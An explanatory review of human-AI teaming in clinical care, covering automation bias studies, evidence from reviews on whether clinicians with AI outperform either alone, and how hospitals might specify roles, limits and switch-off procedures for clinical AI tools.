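# Human-AI Teaming in Clinical Care: Competencies, Measures and Recovery When the AI Fails

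## What a human-AI team is and why teaming is proposed as a discipline

A human-AI team in clinical care consists of one or more clinicians and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that jointly contribute to a clinical task, such as reading scans, spotting patients who are getting worse, choosing drug doses or writing notes. Calling them a team does not imply that the AI is a colleague with goals of its own. Research on this joint work, called human-AI teaming, draws on studies of doctors using diagnostic software and on a much older literature about automation in factories and cockpits. In January 2026, a group of clinicians and airline safety staff proposed that medicine treat human-AI teaming as a discipline in its own right.

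### One marked scan, nine readers

A radiologist opens a magnetic resonance scan of the arteries in a patient's brain. Software has already outlined a small bulge on one artery as a possible aneurysm, a weak spot in the vessel wall that can burst and bleed. The bulge is a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a smaller branch leaves the artery.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same twenty scans twice, once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had falsely marked at least one spot as an aneurysm. Three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience rated the falsely marked spots as certainly free of aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Their recommendations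 for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Three board-certified neuroradiologists rated the spots as certainly free of aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

The same marks also helped the residents. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a reader or test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share without it whom the reader or test correctly clears. With the AI, the residents' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the sample was so small that this drop could be chance. Averaged over all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%, so the averages don't show the residents' larger gain in sensitivity or their drop in specificity.

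The set-up probably mattered too. Kim and colleagues gave readers five warm-up scans on which every AI mark was right, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the plain images. No group judged the scans before seeing the marks, so the study cannot show how much of the residents' shift came from that order. A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reports that the way human and AI are combined seems to affect the benefit.

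Twelve aneurysms in twenty scans is also far more than in ordinary practice, where about 2% of people have one. Among 1,000 people, a reader with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 19 of the 20 aneurysms and raise 49 false alarms among the other 980. When a condition is this rare, most alarms are false even if the test is good, so the team's performance depends heavily on how clinicians handle false alarms.

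### Terms for reliance and failure

The residents' shift is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Experience protected the neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study much better, possibly because a mark on an artery is easier to inspect and dismiss than a grade for a whole image. The suggestions in the mammogram study were simulated, and 12 of the 40 that counted were wrong, so the figures do not translate directly into error rates on a ward.

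Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. The multi-society radiology statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* describes algorithmic aversion, in which readers reject information because an algorithm supplied it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both, which is difficult because the clinician usually does not know at the time whether the advice is correct.

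Complacency is a decline in how carefully people check a system that usually works. It gradually reduces situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, why, and what is likely to come next. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in patients, equipment, practice or software. For example, after a hospital replaces a scanner, software that learned from the old images may begin to miss things. This is a silent failure if the software keeps producing plausible output and no alarm sounds.

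Unaided performance is how well clinicians do the task without the AI. Augmentation means the team does better than the clinician alone, and full complementarity means it does better than either the clinician or the AI alone.

### Three common arrangements

**Assistant or second reader.** An AI assistant shows the clinician marks or scores, as in the aneurysm study, while an AI second reader assesses the images separately. Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI can replace one of them. This was the most common design in the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed, with a human specialist settling disagreements. A simpler version omits the specialist and recalls every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flags.

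The rule for combining two readers' decisions can matter as much as the choice of software. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each catch 80% of cancers, each wrongly flag 10% of healthy women, and make their mistakes independently. If one flag is enough for recall, the pair catches 96% of cancers and recalls 19% of healthy women. If both must flag, it catches 64% and recalls 1%. Real mistakes are rarely independent, though. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, notes that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only where the human readers do not share them.

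Teams also differ in when the clinician sees the AI output. In concurrent use, it appears together with the case, and in sequential use, it appears after the clinician has judged the case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which radiologists finished their normal reading without seeing the AI's output. Senior readers then reviewed the cases of women whom the AI had flagged but the radiologists had cleared.

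Some AI systems sort cases or allocate them to radiologists. In MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings, so the trial tested sorting and assistance together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In other designs, the software clears the lowest-risk images without a human reading them. Sorting can also leave radiologists with a higher proportion of cancers among the images they read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the risk that this may shift their threshold for calling something suspicious without their noticing.

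In a drafting arrangement, the AI writes a note or report and the clinician checks and signs it. Rajpurkar and Topol, whose 2025 editorial is the subject of RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, anticipate general systems that prepare cases and draft reports. They would rather give the AI and the radiologist separate parts of the workflow because merging them in a single reading can lead to automation bias and to its opposite, neglect of the AI, according to a passage quoted in Radiology Business. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent drafts make automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

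### The proposal of Ong and colleagues

The proposal appeared in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), published in npj Digital Medicine on 31 January 2026. Seven of the ten authors are from eye research centres and hospitals in London, Oxford, Tübingen, Vienna and Linz, and the other three work in Lufthansa's flight safety department. The article is a Perspective, a form in which authors argue from experience and existing literature, and it contains no new data.

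Ong and colleagues' central image is of AI as a "digital copilot". The clinician stays in command and accountable for the overall judgement, while the AI contributes consistency and fast pattern recognition. With an autopilot, by contrast, people hand over control and sit back. Ong and colleagues set this out on a grid with two axes, the level of automation and the clinician's agency, meaning the room left for the clinician's own judgement. High automation with low agency breeds complacency. Low automation with low agency is work by rigid protocol, and low automation with high agency is the traditional apprenticeship. They want medicine to aim for high automation with high agency, but they do not offer a way to measure where a given clinic sits on the grid.

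Five recommendations follow:

1. Hospitals should monitor how clinicians perform without AI and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice.
2. Medical training should build independent reasoning and practical skills before it introduces AI.
3. The profession should agree on the minimum digital and technical competencies for clinicians who use AI.
4. Clinicians should train regularly in simulations, including scenarios in which the AI fails.
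5. Clinicians should understand in working terms what an AI's output rests on, so that they know when to use it and when to stop.

The wording in Ong and colleagues' article is cautious, often using "should be considered" and "could consider". HTN (2026), a health technology news site, reported the same list in firmer terms, as a call for unaided practice requirements and mandatory simulation.

Ong and colleagues end by proposing that human-AI interaction in medicine become a discipline with defined competencies, measurable outcomes and explicit recovery mechanisms for when the AI fails. They argue that safety depends on the team and not on the technology alone, so regulators who certify the device should also consider how to regulate the human-AI pair. Their evidence for urgency is thin by their own account. Parallel examples in clinical care are only "starting to emerge", and the main one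 is an observational study of colonoscopy.

Ong and colleagues are also much more specific about competencies than about recovery. A working recovery mechanism needs at least three parts: disengagement, fallback and return to service. Disengagement means deciding to stop using the AI's output, and doing so, for one case, one unit or the whole institution. Fallback is the prepared way of doing the task in the meantime. Return to service covers the checks and approval needed before anyone uses the AI again. Ong and colleagues touch on disengagement through a pilots' rule for reducing the level of automation and a comparison with automated anaesthesia, but they don't describe fallback or return to service.

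### Older roots in automation research

Much of the argument appears in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching is inexperienced again, and has to take over just when something unusual is happening. The watching is also unreliable, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

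Bainbridge argued that if engineers install a computer because human judgement is not good enough, asking a human to check its decisions is an impossible task. Her remedies included practice, alarms and the design rule that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also expected the most successful systems to need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

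Her argument fits some clinical arrangements better than others. A radiologist who reads every scan with the AI's marks on it still practices reading scans every day, while a clinician who mostly approves AI drafts is more like the plant operator she describes.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Earlier researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both with one model centred on attention. They also found both in experts as well as novices. These findings are a problem for any programme that relies on telling busy clinicians to be more careful.

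In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to her own field, human factors engineering, which studies how people and technical systems work together. The field relies on training, procedures, design and automation, and each of these can worsen the problem it is meant to reduce. Most of the five recommendations above are training or procedures, so the objection applies to them too.

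### Teammate or tool

The word "team" is disputed. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, treats AI as a member of the diagnostic team. Its example is a 72-year-old woman whose smart watch warned her three times in a month of an abnormal heart rhythm. She felt well, did not trust the watch, and told nobody until her yearly checkup. Unlike a stethoscope, which a clinician has to use, the watch produced a finding with no clinician present. Once a machine contributes findings of its own, somebody has to decide who acts on them and who is responsible for the result. That is the best argument for treating AI as a teammate, and it does not require the machine to resemble a person. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* states that the word "team" does not imply human-like agency and uses it to argue for clear lines of authority.

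The argument for calling clinical AI a "tool" starts from what current systems can do. The scoping review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* cites a prominent definition from O'Neill and colleagues, which requires that people recognise the AI as a distinct team member and that all members strive for a common goal. Clinical software does not easily meet this definition. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 works and concluded that current systems remain largely passive. *Human-AI teaming*, a study of clinical teams, points out that AI that regulators certify as a medical device typically stops learning once in use, so it cannot learn what its human colleagues know. When participants in *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* tried to apply the usual measures of team quality to AI members, they had trouble with "effort" and "rewards".

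The disagreement is partly about definitions. Endsley, whom the scoping review also cites, separates AI that supports human performance from teams whose members support and adapt to each other. The aneurysm software belongs in the first group. A hospital can call it a tool and still measure how the radiologist and the software perform together, which is the part of the team idea that matters most for patients. Calling software a "partner" is risky because it suggests that the software can share the blame. Ong and colleagues leave overall judgement with the clinician, but they say developers and health organisations must share accountability.

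### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

*AI in medicine vs. aviation* (Lazarus, 2026) opens with a doctor whose plane landed itself in near-zero visibility and who saw in this a lesson for AI in health care. Lazarus, also a physician, argues that the autopilot metaphor fails. Ong and colleagues also reject the metaphor but still draw principles from aviation. Medicine has already borrowed surgical checklists, safety time-outs and simulation training from flight safety.

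They concede that health care differs from aviation in several ways. Patients vary biologically and make their own decisions, while aircraft of one type are standardised. Aviation has central, well-funded safety bodies, but their equivalents in health care are often fragmented or short of money. One regulator can impose a rule on every airline, whereas a similar rule in health care may have to pass through hundreds of hospitals, each with its own software and budget. Aviation also still has problems with how pilots use automation. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle without noticing that they had set it wrongly, and the plane became too slow to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco.

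The most important difference for recovery is in the machines. An automatic landing system has stated operating limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. Its designers also planned for particular failures and built standard alerts for them. A large language model, the kind of AI that drafts notes and answers questions in prose, can produce a confident false statement without any alert. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can give generative AI comparable limits and warnings. Until they do, a hospital that copies pilots' drills will be training staff to respond to alerts they may not get.

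## What reviews say human-AI teams achieve

The case for treating teaming as a discipline assumes that clinicians and AI can do more together than clinicians alone. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of studies, in medicine and elsewhere, but the conclusions of several reviews seem to conflict. In the largest clinical review, 121 of 140 studies reported positive findings, yet reviewers who looked for teams that outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone found few.

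### Better than the clinician, seldom better than both

The broadest comparison is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which averaged the results of 106 experiments from many fields. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on how people talk about AI, gives the main figures. People with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

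A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 standard deviations puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. A loss of 0.23 puts the average human-AI combination ahead of only about 41% of the better partner's scores when working alone.

Clinical studies show a similar pattern. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found weak complementarity common and strong complementarity rare. The weak form corresponds broadly to augmentation. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams achieved full complementarity less often than expected. Results also varied with the clinician's expertise and with whether the clinician used the AI concurrently or sequentially.

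An invented example shows how a team can easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a clinician and an AI judge the same 100 cases, and the clinician is right on 75 and the AI on 85. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 20, and the AI is right on 15 of those. If the clinician settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the team would get about 80 cases right, which counts as augmentation. To beat the AI as well, the clinician would have to settle at least 16 of the 20 disagreements correctly, which takes a good sense of when the AI is wrong.

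Results from Vaccaro's group, as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), fit this reasoning. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Apparently, people who were better at the task could accept the AI's good suggestions and reject the rest, while weaker performers overruled it too often or in the wrong places.

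Full complementarity does occur. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers combined diagnoses from physicians and large language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups did better than individual physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. The likely reason, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which credits this work to Zöller and colleagues, is that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than one model's errors differed from another's. But the researchers combined the diagnoses themselves, so no physician had to decide whether to believe a model, as a clinician on a ward must do every time.

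The way the partners work together can also make their errors more alike. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician and 3% when it answered first. The paper argues that complementarity is a local claim about one task, mix of cases, model version and workflow. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it just as narrowly, as something a team achieves or fails to achieve on a given task and dataset. On either account, a hospital cannot assume that a result from elsewhere will hold for its own patients, or that its own result will hold after a software update.

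### What the positive studies compared

The figure of 121 out of 140 comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026). They searched for studies from January 2015 to 27 October 2025 and screened 17,463 records to learn how studies define effectiveness, what helps collaboration succeed, and which questions of safety and accountability come up. Scoping reviews map what researchers have studied without calculating an average effect.

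Each research team chose its own outcome, and Strong and colleagues counted favourable results on accuracy, speed and user acceptance alike as positive. A note-writing tool that doctors liked therefore counts as much towards the 121 as software that helped them find more fractures. Most of the studies (88) were about diagnosis, where accuracy was the most common main measure. Of the 11 studies of paperwork, nine gathered interviews, observations or written comments, and only three measured time objectively.

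Many of the studies also did not compare clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI. Strong and colleagues found 86 that did (elsewhere they give the number as 87), and 76 of these were positive. By subtraction, about 45 of the 121 positive results came from studies without that comparison. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that included it, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 could show augmentation but not full complementarity. The two findings do not contradict each other, because Strong's group mostly counted teams that did better than the clinician alone, while Liu's also looked at whether they did better than the AI alone.

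If a clinician must make the final decision, augmentation is the right test, because the practical choice is between a clinician with the AI and a clinician without it. But to interpret a disappointing result, a hospital still needs to know how the AI performs alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. Without the chatbot's solo result, a hospital would probably have blamed the software and looked for a better one, when the problem was how the physicians used it.

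Such results have led some people to ask what the clinician adds. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that on complex medical reasoning, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems, but acknowledges that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. A written case already contains a selection of the relevant facts, which someone on a ward would first have to find.

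### Expertise

Jackson and colleagues looked at why AI support only sometimes helps. They searched for studies from June 2013 to 1 May 2025 and kept 45 of 5,850 articles. Each study had to include at least 30 health professionals, because differences between people are hard to see in smaller groups.

Researchers had studied expertise more than any other factor. Nine studies found that experts and non-experts gained about equally from AI, six found a larger gain for non-experts, and two found a larger gain for experts. (These total 17, although Jackson and colleagues' discussion says 16.) The most frequent result was therefore no clear difference, though there is some support for the common belief that AI mainly helps beginners. Strong and colleagues also saw signs of larger gains among less experienced clinicians, but they present this only as a hypothesis because they did not systematically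 collect results by experience level.

The results on behaviour were just as divided. In five of ten studies, experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and the other five showed no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mostly changes how readily people accept advice. Whether accepting it helps depends on how good the clinician is compared with the AI, as we would also expect from the split in Vaccaro's results. A specialist loses little by dismissing a mediocre tool but much more by dismissing one that is better than they are, and they may not notice when a tool has become better. Job titles are a poor guide to how a clinician compares with the AI, partly because the studies defined experts differently, some by years of experience and others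 by level of training.

### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to help clinicians judge an AI's advice. These may be a coloured patch showing which part of a scan influenced the result, a set of similar past cases, or a list of the factors behind a risk score. In Jackson's review, 13 studies measured whether explanations improved performance. Five found that they did, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the same kind of AI without them.

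Strong and colleagues also included displays of uncertainty and reviewed 53 studies. In 38 of them, explanations or confidence scores made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy, while 22 reported that some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. The two counts total 60, so at least seven studies reported both benefits and drawbacks.

The results are mixed partly because an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations led clinicians to accept the AI's mistakes more often. In two others, seeing the reasons for wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it. The type of explanation may also matter. Explanations of the individual decision worked better than general descriptions of the model in two studies, one of which measured performance and the other agreement with the AI.

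Showing clinicians the AI's certainty carries a similar risk. In one study from Jackson's review, doing so improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the certainty shown was high. In another, explanations helped experts with low-certainty advice but did not help non-experts. A hospital offered explanations as a safety feature should ask for results on cases where the AI was wrong, because an average over all cases can hide the harm.

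### Trust

Of the 140 studies in Strong's review, 57 measured trust. Most of these, 41, used questionnaires or similar self-reports, and 17 observed what clinicians did, such as how often they overrode the AI. Only six measured calibration, which tests for appropriate reliance by comparing clinicians' decisions with whether the AI was right. (Some studies used more than one method.)

In 28 of the 57 studies, clinicians reported more trust, more confidence or more willingness to use the AI. This isn't necessarily good news for a hospital, because greater trust would help clinicians when the AI is right but hurt them when it is wrong. In nine of ten studies that Jackson and colleagues examined, clinicians performed worse when the AI gave them wrong advice. Two studies found that clinicians agreed with bad advice less often than with good advice, but they often could not tell the two apart.

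Trust can also fall too far. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw the AI make errors, even though the AI was still performing within its expected range. For example, a clinician who sees the AI miss an obvious fracture may dismiss its later correct findings.

Kargarnovin and colleagues' review of teaming across sectors suggests some reasons why calibration is hard. In work by Kelly and colleagues, people overestimated AI teammates and assumed that an AI good at one kind of problem would be good at others. They never fully learned its strengths and weaknesses, even with repeated exposure and feedback. Bansal and colleagues found that an update meant to make an AI more accurate could make the team worse, because users had learned where the old version failed and the new one failed elsewhere. Most of these experiments were not clinical,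 but a hospital whose supplier updates the software every few months could face the same problem.

Little is known about whether clinicians are better than other people at learning how an AI behaves. Only one of the 45 studies Jackson reviewed followed decisions over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the AI.

### Clinicians working with language models

Most of this evidence comes from systems that give a label, a score or a mark on an image. For large language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to 28 June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians using a model with clinicians working without one. They found ten peer-reviewed studies, and each pooled result rests on only two or three of them.

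Clinicians with a model scored an average of 4.88 percentage points higher on scales that combined diagnosis and management. The improvement was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). The 95% prediction interval ran from −31.65 to 41.42.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the studies have measured the average effect, whereas a prediction interval estimates where the true effect is likely to fall in a new setting, allowing for differences in patients, staff and software. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model is a new setting, so it needs the prediction interval. When that interval includes zero, the evidence does not rule out that the hospital's clinicians would do worse with the model than without it.

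Wang's interval is so wide because two studies contain almost no information about how much results vary between hospitals, and its width should not be read as a forecast of harm. The workload review discussed below gives prediction intervals only where it had at least three studies. A hospital still cannot put a five-point gain into its business case. It would do better to start small, compare its own clinicians with and without the model, and make sure it can withdraw the model if the results are poor.

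The other pooled results were even less informative. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as unaided clinicians, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74. If unaided clinicians get half of their cases right, no tool can more than double that, so most of the range is impossible in practice. There was no overall difference in time taken. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always outperform it.

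The most worrying findings concern documentation. The quality of notes improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues do not specify in their abstract whether these are shares of documents or of statements. The difference matters because a letter with a third of its sentences wrong would be useless, which is much worse than one wrong sentence in every third letter. Either way, clinicians have a lot of checking to do before they sign such drafts.

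Newer work has not settled the matter. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, clinical officers with a language model wrote better notes. But editing AI drafts did not clearly save time in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) argue in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* that researchers still report safety, human oversight and effects on workflow sparsely and inconsistently.

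### Workload

If AI makes clinicians' work easier, it may be worth having even when accuracy stays the same. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) is a systematic review and meta-analysis of 21 studies from January 2015 to January 2026, with 2,885 health professionals in total. It included only studies that used validated questionnaires.

Thirteen of the studies were about ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Clinicians who used it reported less effort and less time pressure. In three studies, their odds of burnout were about half as high (odds ratio 0.47, where 1 means no difference). The confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.86, excludes 1, but the prediction interval runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout in another hospital could fall sharply or become much more common.

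Much of this evidence came from volunteers keen to try the software, and few studies followed them for longer than three months. The health system that ran one study had invested in the company whose product it tested. The abstract rates the evidence that ambient documentation reduces mental workload as moderately certain, but the detailed ratings range from very low for mental demand to moderate for effort.

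Other kinds of AI gave less encouraging results. In a German study of prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with AI, and workload did not change significantly. When a children's emergency department introduced sepsis alerts, workload scores rose from 43 to 57. In a simulation of massive blood transfusion, however, clinicians' workload scores were lower with decision-support software (57.1) than with paper guidance (64.5). Averaging results across these tools would make little sense, and the review pooled only the studies of ambient documentation.

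None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure automation bias or the burden of checking the AI's output. Clinicians may feel less strain because the software has taken over tedious typing, or because they have stopped reading its drafts carefully. A workload questionnaire cannot distinguish between the two, and Wang's error rates suggest that the difference matters.

### Weaknesses of the reviews

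| Review | Question | Search period | Studies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | How do studies define and explain successful collaboration, and what do they report about safety? | January 2015 to October 2025 | 140 | Scoping review, no pooled effect |
| Jackson and colleagues | What changes the effect of AI advice on clinicians? | June 2013 to May 2025 | 45 | Scoping review, at least 30 participants per study |
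| Wang and colleagues | Do clinicians do better with a language model than without one? | To June 2025 | 10 | Systematic review and meta-analysis |
| Kargarnovin and colleagues | Where have researchers tested teaming, and which aspects? | January 2015 to August 2025 | 104, of which 9% in health care | Systematic review and keyword mapping |
| *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* | Does clinical AI change workload and burnout? | January 2015 to January 2026 | 21 | Systematic review, with meta-analysis for ambient documentation |

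The reviews' search periods overlap heavily, so some reviews probably include the same experiments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had covered different experiments.

Two of the largest reviews did not assess the quality of the studies they included. Strong and colleagues made no formal assessment of bias and expect their sample to over-represent positive findings. Kargarnovin and colleagues chose a systematic review partly because it involves evaluating study quality, but then decided that their studies were too varied to appraise formally. The workload review did assess risk of bias. Of its 18 studies without full randomisation into separate groups, it rated eight at serious risk and two at critical risk.

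Most of the evidence also comes from artificial conditions. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson's review took place in real clinical environments, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers had written. Simulation is a sensible way to study how people react to wrong advice, because researchers can control when it appears. But it provides little evidence of how often a real system would be wrong, or whether a tired, busy doctor would behave like a volunteer completing a survey.

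Even fewer studies measure patient outcomes. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong's review, four defined effectiveness by patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis. Most of the others assessed only the decision. Strong and colleagues point out that finding more disease does not help patients if staffing or access to treatment stays the same.

The evidence is also dated. Only three of Jackson's studies used language models, and none of the five searches in the table extends beyond January 2026. Newer models may give better advice, which should help clinicians who tend to accept it. But if Vaccaro's split still holds, stronger AI will also increase the number of tasks on which the combination does worse than the AI alone. The gap between augmentation and full complementarity could therefore widen even as teams improve.

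For a hospital planning for AI failure, the most serious gap is that neither Strong's nor Jackson's review reports a study that took a clinical team through the whole sequence of noticing a fault, working without the AI and bringing it back. The 13 studies in Jackson's review that compared right and wrong advice come closest, but an occasional bad suggestion is different from a system that has been wrong for days after an update. Strong and colleagues found that researchers rarely raised clinicians' loss of skill and had not evaluated it systematically over time. Six of the 140 studies proposed monitoring for drift, and 11 proposed building in ways for clinicians to contest or override the AI. One study in Strong's review, an intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, recorded how often clinicians stopped or asked for help.

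## Writing down who does what, in which order and within which limits

A team specification is a short document that sets out how clinicians and an AI system share one clinical task. A hospital needs one before measuring performance, because results depend on this arrangement as much as on the software. An accuracy figure for a chest X-ray tool means little without knowing who looked at the image first and who made the final decision.

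*Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (Khashu, 2026) proposes a framework that covers much of what such a document needs. Khashu, who works for the US hospital company HCA Healthcare, argues that hospitals should govern the decision an AI influences rather than the prediction it makes. The framework is conceptual and Khashu reports no test of it, so the items below rest on reasoning, and a well-written document should not be expected to improve care by itself.

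### What the specification has to settle

**The task and its endpoint.** A usable entry names the decision, the patients and the moment. Instead of "detect pneumonia", which is too vague, it might say "decide, before an adult leaves the emergency department, whether the chest X-ray shows a pneumonia that needs treatment". The endpoint is the result the hospital will use to judge the work, such as the share of pneumonias that doctors treated before the patient went home. Choosing an endpoint can expose a conflict between goals. In Khashu's example, using AI to shorten hospital stays can conflict with clinicians' concern for safety unless the hospital has decided how to weigh the two.

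The entry should list everyone who will see the AI's output and when it will appear. If the AI's marks appear in the hospital's ordinary image viewer, the radiologist will see them, but so will the emergency doctor and the surgeon on the ward, who may not have been trained to use them.

For each decision, the document should name the one role that makes it and state whether the AI's output is advice or an instruction to act. Khashu links ambiguity on this point both to clinicians relying too much on the tool and to their giving up on it.

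**What the AI may do without approval** works best as a list of verbs: sort, hide, alert, write, order, send. Even sorting can delay care, because moving one patient up a queue moves others down, and a patient far enough down may wait hours for a reading. A hospital might let software move urgent cases up but forbid it to remove any case from the queue.

**Operating limits** are the patients, inputs and conditions within which the AI may be used. The hospital starts from the supplier's instructions and narrows them to what it has checked locally. Each limit needs a way to detect cases that fall outside it. A computer can read a patient's age from the record, but a rule against blurred images works only if a person or a program judges the blur. Khashu recommends that, outside the limits, the system fall back to a safe mode that leaves people in control, rather than continue to produce misleading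 output.

For language models, the limits should include the software version and what a complete answer contains. In a trial described below, a diagnostic assistant could give different doctors different suggestions for the same written case. In 10% of the cases in one arm, it left out the main feature under test, a comparison of its own reasoning with the doctor's.

The team should write down how it settles disagreements between a clinician and the software. The clinician's view may prevail, a third person may decide, or the patient may have another test. Any of these can work, but the entry should set a time limit and name someone who is available at night. It should also protect clinicians who overrule the software. Khashu wants them to be able to contest a recommendation without penalty, which rules out league tables of who overrides most.

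A clinician should be able to disregard the AI system's output for one patient, someone on every shift should be able to switch the system off for the unit, and a named manager should be able to withdraw it across the hospital. If only the IT department can turn the system off, and its staff work office hours, nobody can turn it off at night or on weekends. The numerical triggers for stopping the system need separate work.

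### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

The order of work has attracted more direct research than the other entries, and the findings seem to contradict the usual advice. The abstract of Liu's review, which Fitton (2025) posted on the HIFA forum, reports larger gains from concurrent use than from sequential use, in which clinicians judge the case first. Only one of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, by Cabitza and colleagues, tested order, and it found that clinicians performed better when the AI's advice came before their own assessment.

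Strong and colleagues, however, recommend in their discussion that systems encourage clinicians to reason independently before seeing the AI's output. They do not present this as a tested result. They are concerned with keeping clinicians skilled and alert over years, whereas the experiments measured scores over a set of cases. The recommendation and the experimental results could both be right, because seeing the AI's output early may improve accuracy in the short term and still weaken clinicians' judgement over time.

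#### The Everett trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. The analysis covered 70 US-licensed physicians, 39 residents and 31 fully trained attendings, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source.

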